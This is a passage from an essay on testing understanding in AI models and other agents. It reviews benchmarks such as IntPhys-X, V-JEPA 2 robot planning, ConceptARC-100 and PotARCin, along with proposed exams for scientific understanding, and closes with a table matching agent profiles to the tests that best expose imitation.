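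The gap between models and people has persisted. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues introduced a test called IntPhys-X in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. A model has to match a sound to the video of the event that made it, or a video to its sound, and cannot do so from either alone. On the simpler tasks, their own model averaged 65.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3. People scored between 84 and 99 per cent across the tasks.

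### Plans for a robot arm

To plan, a model has to predict how different actions would turn out, and not just what will happen next in a video it is watching. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, added a second predictor to their video model and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, which included the arm's movements. The arm then planned in four steps:

1. A person supplied a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place.
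2. The program tried out 800 possible movements in the model and compared each predicted result with the photograph.
3. It kept the best ones and tried variations on them, for ten rounds in all.
4. The arm made the winning movement, the camera took a new picture, and the planning started again.

The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Another system, which had learned by imitating human operators, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box.

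This result rules out a model that ignores what the arm does. Hristov and colleagues confirmed the point for three other planning models by feeding them the wrong action, which raised their errors. But people had done much of the planning in advance. For each object they supplied three photographs, showing the arm holding it, the object near its goal, and the object in place. The program moved from one photograph to the next at fixed times. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

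The arm therefore chose its movements but not the order of the steps. Choosing movements requires little knowledge of mechanisms, just as Haavelmo's driver needs little to know which pedal position gives which speed. This may explain how V-JEPA 2 can support successful plans yet score close to chance on IntPhys 2. Planning further ahead is harder because each prediction builds on the errors of the last. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues used models to plan routes to goals about nine seconds away, their best planner succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time when the goal was a picture and 19.1 per cent when it was a sound.

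A closer counterpart to the trap tube would put a gap in the table between the cup and its goal, with no photograph of the detour. If the arm went round the gap, then went straight across once someone had covered it, it would be avoiding a hole only when the cup would fall in. The crows did not do this with their food and the open hole.

### Ten grids for one rule

Another wordless test is to give a system many new cases of a single rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection built for this test, ConceptARC-100. It has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts in ConceptARC, the set of grid puzzles for which Beger and colleagues had graded models' stated rules by hand. Each puzzle gives three examples of a change to a grid, then ten new grids to which the solver must make the same change.

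The researchers tested only models that anyone can download. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2 per cent.

If the model had either grasped each puzzle's rule completely or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of puzzles. If it had a 63.5 per cent chance of solving each grid, whatever the puzzle, it would have solved all ten in only about one puzzle in 100. The actual share lies between the two, so the model seems to grasp some rules firmly and many others only partly.

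Solving all ten grids is a severe standard, though. A solver who knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would complete all ten only 60 per cent of the time. The grids themselves were not usually the cause of the failures, because in 68.9 per cent of the puzzles each grid was solved by at least one of the models.

The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten test grids 2 per cent of the time when trained on three examples of each puzzle, and 58.3 per cent of the time when trained on 24. With only three examples, it had apparently learned partial rules that happened to fit them.

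To see how Qwen3.5-27B groups the puzzles internally, Mondorf and colleagues recorded its activity just after it had read the three examples. They took one puzzle, a second that shared a label with it and a third that did not, and checked whether the first puzzle's activity was more similar to the second's than to the third's. Chance would again give 50 per cent. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, it was more similar 73.4 per cent of the time when the label was the operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, but only 64.5 per cent of the time when the label was the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". Comparing only puzzles whose grids looked alike hardly changed the result for operations.

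The model thus groups a puzzle about removing things inside a box more closely with other puzzles about removing things than with other puzzles about boxes. This is reasonable, because the operation is part of the rule and the designers' labels are only one way to sort the puzzles. But the rule also determines which objects to change, and the grouping by that feature was the weakest, at 57.7 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues haven't yet altered the model's activity to see whether its answers change, so nobody knows whether it uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

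Ten grids all test the same use of a rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five uses with 400 older puzzles of the same type. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, identify which pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a starting grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent.

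Part of this fall is due to chance, since a model with an independent 80 per cent chance on each test would pass all five only a third of the time. But the researchers also compared five different tests with five repeats of one test, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, somewhat more than the 20.2 per cent for the repeats. Models also sometimes stated a rule correctly as a program but failed to apply it in a fresh conversation, where they couldn't look up the program and misjudged pairs of grids that it would have classified correctly.

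### What, why and what if

An examiner who can use words can ask for reasons as well as answers. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose an exam for both, which develops the criterion of their co-author de Regt that scientists should see roughly what follows from a theory. It has three kinds of question:

- *What-questions* ask for facts, such as the charge of an electron.
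- *Why-questions* ask for an explanation, often with a contrast, such as why one patient recovered and another did not.
- *What-if questions* ask about changes, as they did with the tank.

Barman and colleagues illustrate what-if questions with a weight bouncing on a spring. The time of one bounce is proportional to the square root of mass divided by stiffness, so anyone who can use the formula can work out that a spring four times as stiff halves the time. They also suggest asking what would happen if the spring broke. To answer that, a student has to know that the spring pulls the weight back, which isn't in the formula.

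The exam also includes questions that are less demanding than what-if questions because, Barman and colleagues argue, understanding comes in degrees. With what-if questions alone, an agent that can explain some things but can't yet work out what would happen if something changed would score the same as one that knows nothing. They therefore score each agent, giving some questions more weight than others.

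They also argue that understanding is an ability, so examiners can ignore what happens inside the agent. Block's machine, which could have every answer on file, is a counterexample to this as a definition. It is less of a problem for the exam, because nobody could build such a list, and they recommend using unusual contrasts and asking for answers that candidates can't find online. Mancoridis and colleagues raise a more practical worry, because their models defined concepts correctly and then misused them. An exam for machines therefore has to test more kinds of use than an exam for people, as *PotARCin* does.

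The proposal also improves on an earlier test in which a machine teaches a human student and a referee compares their explanations. If the referee can't tell which is better, the machine passes. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would examine the student before and after the lesson, with different questions, and examine the teacher separately. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters in much this way, and the lesson needed no explanation from AlphaZero.

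The benchmark is still a plan and has produced no scores, though according to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt and his colleagues have begun to study whether it is feasible. As it stands, an agent that can't speak would fail most of it. Yet the operator can answer both what-if and why-questions by what he does to the tank. The examiners would need to add tasks that can be answered through actions, and they do allow different agents to be tested in different ways.

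### Predicting, reaching goals, explaining and recreating

An older proposal already combines tasks with questions. In 2016 Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, in *About Understanding*, defined an agent's understanding of something by how completely and accurately its internal models represent the thing's parts and their relations. They recommend testing four abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

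- *Predicting* is the weakest evidence, because an agent can often predict from things that merely go together, as the sailor does with the barometer.
- *Reaching goals* takes more, because the agent has to know which changes bring about which results. Producing a plan that works is enough, so an agent without hands can also take the test.
- *Explaining* guards against plans that succeed through a trick, without a correct idea of the causes.
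- *Recreating* means building a model of the thing that has all its essential features. Thórisson and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who left a note on his blackboard to the effect that he didn't understand what he couldn't create.

They treat these abilities as evidence about the agent's models, whereas Barman and colleagues identify understanding with the abilities themselves. An examiner who leaves one out may wrongly attribute understanding to the agent or fail to detect it.

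The ranking is doubtful where it puts explaining above reaching goals. Explaining is stronger evidence only if the agent worked the explanation out, and the reciter could get full marks for a memorised one. For a system trained on most of what people have written, a successful plan in an unfamiliar situation may well be better evidence.

Asking someone to recreate a system is a useful test because it needs no words and is hard to do from a list. An examiner can ask the operator to build a second tank that behaves like the first. If his model has a separate part for the leak, he will drill a hole. An operator with only the fused formula might fit a pump that removes half the water every night, and his tank would show the same levels as the one with the hole. An examiner who looked only at the levels would pass both operators, so she should also ask each to make his tank lose a quarter of its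 water, and then none, and see what he changes. Copying the original part by part is not an adequate test, since someone can copy a clock wheel by wheel without knowing what any wheel does.

### Four profiles

The most useful test depends on what an agent already seems able to do. If it only predicts, it may be following a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, as the infants may have followed movement, so the examiner should find a case where the cue suggests the wrong answer. If it also plans, it may be repeating plans that have worked before. The examiner should then change a part of the system that the agent has never seen changed, and set a goal that no old plan will reach.

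Agents that can explain but neither predict nor plan may be doing more than reciting. A doctor may correctly trace a patient's paresis to untreated syphilis, although she couldn't have predicted the paresis and can no longer prevent it. To distinguish her from someone who has only memorised the connection, an examiner could describe a patient with similar symptoms who never had syphilis. The doctor will look for another cause, while the reciter will still blame syphilis.

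An agent that predicts, plans and explains is the hardest to judge, because its explanations may have nothing to do with its plans, as with the operator who overheard the plumber. The remedy is to teach the agent something in one way and test it in another, much as the inductive bias probe trains a network on a new task to see what it carries over. A tester could tell the operator that the leak is mended and see whether he gives the tap fewer turns. Alternatively, the tester could mend the leak without telling him, let him watch the level for a few mornings, and ask him what has changed.

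| Profile | Understanding requires an explanation | A working mental model is enough | Prediction is the measure | Test that best exposes an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only | Does not understand | Does not understand, unless the predictions come from a model it can alter | Understands, unless the predictions must also survive changes to the system | A case where the usual cue points to the wrong answer |
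| Predicts and plans without words | Understands if it can recognise the causes, as Strevens allows; does not if it must explain in its own words | Understands, if its plans draw on a model of what depends on what | Understands | A change to an unfamiliar part, with a goal that no old plan will reach |
| Explains only | Understands if it grasps the explanation and does not merely repeat it | Does not understand, unless it can work out what a change would do | Does not understand | A familiar-looking case where the usual explanation is false |
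| Predicts, plans and explains | Understands, if the explanation is correct and it grasps it | Understands, if one model guides both its plans and its explanations | Understands | News in words that should change its plans, or a silent change that should alter its explanation |
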